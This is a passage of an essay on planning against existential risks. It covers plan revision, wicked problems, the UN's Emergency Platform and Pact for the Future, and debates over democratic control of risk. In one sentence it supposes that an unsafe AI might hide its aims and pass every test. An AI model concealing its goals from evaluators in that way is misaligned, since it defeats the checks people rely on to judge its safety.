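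A long plan is likely to meet at least one such surprise. If there is a 5% chance each year of a discovery that reverses an important part of the plan, the chance of avoiding one is about 60% over ten years and about 21% over 30. The 5% is only an illustration, but at any constant rate above zero, the chance of avoiding such a discovery eventually approaches zero. A planner can prepare by starting with steps that would be useful under many revised plans, such as training staff, building laboratories and storing food. By contrast, a government that had handed its nuclear missiles to an AI might not be able to take them back if the plan changed.

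### When people disagree about the problem

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), a classic work on public policy by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, raises a deeper objection. Textbooks, Lindblom wrote, expected officials to list and rank their values, identify every possible policy, work out all the consequences and choose the best. He thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, because people disagree about the ranking and often discover what they value only when they face a particular choice. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try something and correct it later, and Lindblom thought they were right to do so.

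He also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported an extension of old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare system, while conservatives hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions. Planners could use this kind of agreement. A transhumanist who hopes to settle the galaxy and a farmer who wants the village to survive would disagree about almost any final goal, but both could support better respirators for health workers. People may not need to agree on an end state to carry out much of the early part of a unified plan.

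In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber went further, distinguishing "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each account of the cause implies a different solution. Someone who blames poverty on a weak economy will want new industries, while someone who blames it on a lack of skills will want better schools. A wicked problem also has no point at which it is clearly solved, and every attempt to solve it has consequences.

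AI fits this description closely. Some people see the main problem as technical and want alignment research. Others see it as a race between countries and want a treaty. Still others think a few companies have too much power and want regulation or public ownership. Even people who agree on what the problem is may not know when to stop working on it. The newcomer proposed cutting the risk of extinction from AI to 1 in 14 million per century, a figure taken from air travel safety, but accepted that any such target was arbitrary.

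Asteroids are close to a tame problem because astronomers agree on what they are looking for, and this may best explain why planning has worked so well there. A unified plan would have to cover both tame and wicked problems, and it would be a mistake to expect equally precise steps for both.

But the two works lead to different advice. Lindblom's remedy depends on taking small steps and being able to correct mistakes. Rittel and Webber warned that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because the planner can't undo its effects. A city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood can't simply restore it afterwards. With existential risks, the worst mistake would leave nobody to correct it. Muddling through is therefore good advice for choosing among DNA screening rules, where officials can repair a weak rule next year, but much more dangerous for deciding when to build a superintelligence.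 Small steps may also be too slow when a necessary tool, such as a way to verify a treaty, takes years to develop.

The natural reply to most of these objections is to keep revising the plan, so that the planner doesn't need to be right about everything at the start. The newcomer wanted a living document, with a public archive of the reasons for each decision so that later readers could find mistakes in them. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating strategies under several possible futures, because neither AI experts nor forecasters can reliably predict the future.

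A plan is harder to revise once people have begun to act on it. A treaty is valuable partly because governments can't change it whenever they like, and a company won't build a respirator factory if the order might be cancelled at the next review. A workable plan would probably have to specify which commitments are firm, for how long, and what evidence would justify breaking them. People could then revise the plan often while rarely changing its largest steps.

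### Who would carry it out

All of this assumes somebody exists to follow the plan. Turchin concedes that his plan "has no agent", so individuals and governments would have to find their own place in it. Without a world government or a superintelligence to choose one plan, he expects a mixture of plans from competing actors.

That mixture might not be bad. Because people have different abilities and opportunities, Baum thinks it could be best for some to work on emerging technology and others on climate change. A virologist who switched to AI because it came first in a central plan would probably waste years. But Baum notes that this leaves open who does what. If people choose the work that suits them, an important job can still go undone, particularly if it is unpleasant or expensive.

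Maintaining the plan is a separate job from carrying it out. A small research group could maintain the document, compare the specialists' plans and report what was missing. It would need only money and credibility, because nobody would have to obey it. Carrying out the plan requires power over armies, laboratories and data centres, which in most countries only the government has, and no national government has authority over the others. The 2022 American law made one official responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but gave that official almost no new power to reduce them.

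### The United Nations

The United Nations is the obvious candidate to carry out a plan, because almost every country belongs to it. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed giving it an "Emergency Platform" for global crises in September 2021, according to the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*. He set out the details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He argued that the response to COVID-19 had been badly coordinated and that existing agencies each dealt with one kind of emergency, while a large enough crisis would affect health, food, energy and finance together.

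The Platform would be a set of procedures agreed in advance, with no permanent institution. Guterres wanted standing authority to activate it, after consulting governments and the relevant agencies, when a crisis was severe, widespread and complex enough. It would bring together political leaders, development banks, companies and scientists, ask each for definite commitments and hold them to account. Other organisations would lend it staff, and it would close after a limited period unless the Secretary-General extended it.

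The Platform would meet a real need, since nobody now has the job of bringing everyone together in a crisis that crosses so many fields. But it would not make the United Nations responsible for a unified plan, because it would start work only after a shock had happened, and Guterres left prevention to other agreements. His seven examples of possible shocks include pandemics, the release of a biological agent and a failure of digital networks, but not nuclear war or AI. Each country would also keep its full sovereignty, so the Platform could ask a government to share its vaccines but not force it to.

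Governments agreed to much less when they adopted *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024) in September 2024. Its Action 54 deals with complex global shocks.

| | Guterres's proposal, 2023 | Action 54 of the Pact, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Standing authority to activate the Platform | Only the authority the Secretary-General already has |
| Task | Convene leaders, secure commitments and check that people keep them | "Consider approaches" to strengthening the response |
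| The Platform | Described in detail | Not mentioned |
| War | Not among the examples | An armed conflict isn't a complex global shock by itself |

Progress on even this modest request has been mostly administrative. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* tracking page, officials had set up an internal task team and written a short paper by mid-2025, and planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses spending to track the same action. Grants from an international fund for pandemic preparedness rose from $547 million to $885 million, while total humanitarian funding fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025, to $27.6 billion. None of these figures measures whether the United Nations could organise a response to the next global crisis.

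The rest of the Pact is the nearest thing the world's governments have to a common plan. It contains 56 actions on subjects as different as hunger, nuclear weapons, digital technology and outer space. A high-level review is due by September 2028. Ponzio and colleagues tracked 40 of the actions with 452 indicators and found progress on 56%, no change on 30% and decline on 14%. Their standard was generous, since they counted a rise from 114 to 118 countries in the Outer Space Treaty as minimal progress. Peace and security had the worst results, with 20% of its indicators declining.

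Governments have to carry out about 80% of the Pact. The United Nations is responsible for only a small part, and it is close to financial collapse, with $1.57 billion in unpaid contributions to its regular budget at the end of 2025 and about 2,900 posts cut from the 2026 budget. Governments also disagreed about the text. At the meeting that adopted the Pact, Russia complained that they had not agreed the document by consensus as they had promised, according to the United Nations record.

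The United Nations could still carry out part of a plan. It can bring rivals together, publish comparisons of what they have done and give a treaty a legitimacy that a group of rich countries could not. In 2026 it appointed 40 members to an international scientific panel on AI, which could give governments a shared account of the risks. It would find it harder to stop a country from building a dangerous system, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's decisions, and those members include the two leading AI powers.

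### Who decides which risks to take

The United Nations' weakness also makes it fairly safe, because a body strong enough to carry out a unified plan against a powerful country's wishes could do great harm. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the danger from efforts to reduce a risk "response risk", and think that people who study existential risk have neglected it.

Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is the history of emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and they argue that temporary measures of this kind tend to become permanent. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority. Governments can justify more extreme measures against greater threats, and extinction is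 the greatest threat. One of the measures Cremer and Kemp fear most is worldwide surveillance, which could entrench a tyranny.

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's goals reflect the values of a small group. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if its technology never advanced much further, even if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years. They doubt that most people would equate such a future with extinction, although they accept that there has been little research on public opinion. The definition matters because it determines what a plan aims for. Planners who think humanity must reach the highest possible level of technology will reject a permanent ban on a dangerous invention, however well the ban might work.

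Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They would bring people with more varied values and backgrounds into the field, and put its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public. They argue that this would be fairer and would also have practical benefits, since diverse groups can make better judgements than groups of similar experts, and voters are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill them. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

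Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cremer and Kemp cite a study in which countries whose governments used more emergency powers had more deaths from natural disasters, even allowing for the disasters' size. But a government may claim extra powers because it knows its hospitals and roads are in poor condition, and their condition could cause the deaths. The United States was also a democracy when it gave its president control of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp would answer, fairly, that this decision escaped democratic control, but that suggests elections are not enough.

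The argument for diverse groups is also limited, because it relies on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page that assumes members of a group share a goal and can recognise a better solution when somebody finds one. Those assumptions are realistic for choosing a respirator, but much less so for superintelligence, where people disagree about the goal and an unsafe system might pass every test. A citizens' assembly would still be useful there, mainly for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because its members can't discover through discussion whether an AI is hiding its aims.

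Voters also might not be more cautious than experts. Cremer and Kemp point out that few people support using nuclear weapons and many support action on climate change. But Bostrom's calculations suggest that people who care only about those now alive could reasonably accept a high risk from superintelligence. Future generations, who have the most to lose, can't vote. One country's voters could also approve a risk to everyone else, so even a perfect national democracy would not settle a decision about superintelligence.

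Speed is the most serious practical difficulty. An assembly needs months to hear evidence, and a government may have only days to respond to an engineered virus. Citizens could partly solve this by deciding in advance when a government may close borders or shut down data centres, who can overrule it and when the powers expire.

Some steps need less scrutiny. Storing food and training doctors put few people in danger, and a health ministry could do both under its normal powers. Cooling the planet, watching whole populations or launching a superintelligence could harm people everywhere and might be impossible to reverse. Cremer and Kemp's case for public approval is strongest for these steps, but the world has no way to vote on them.
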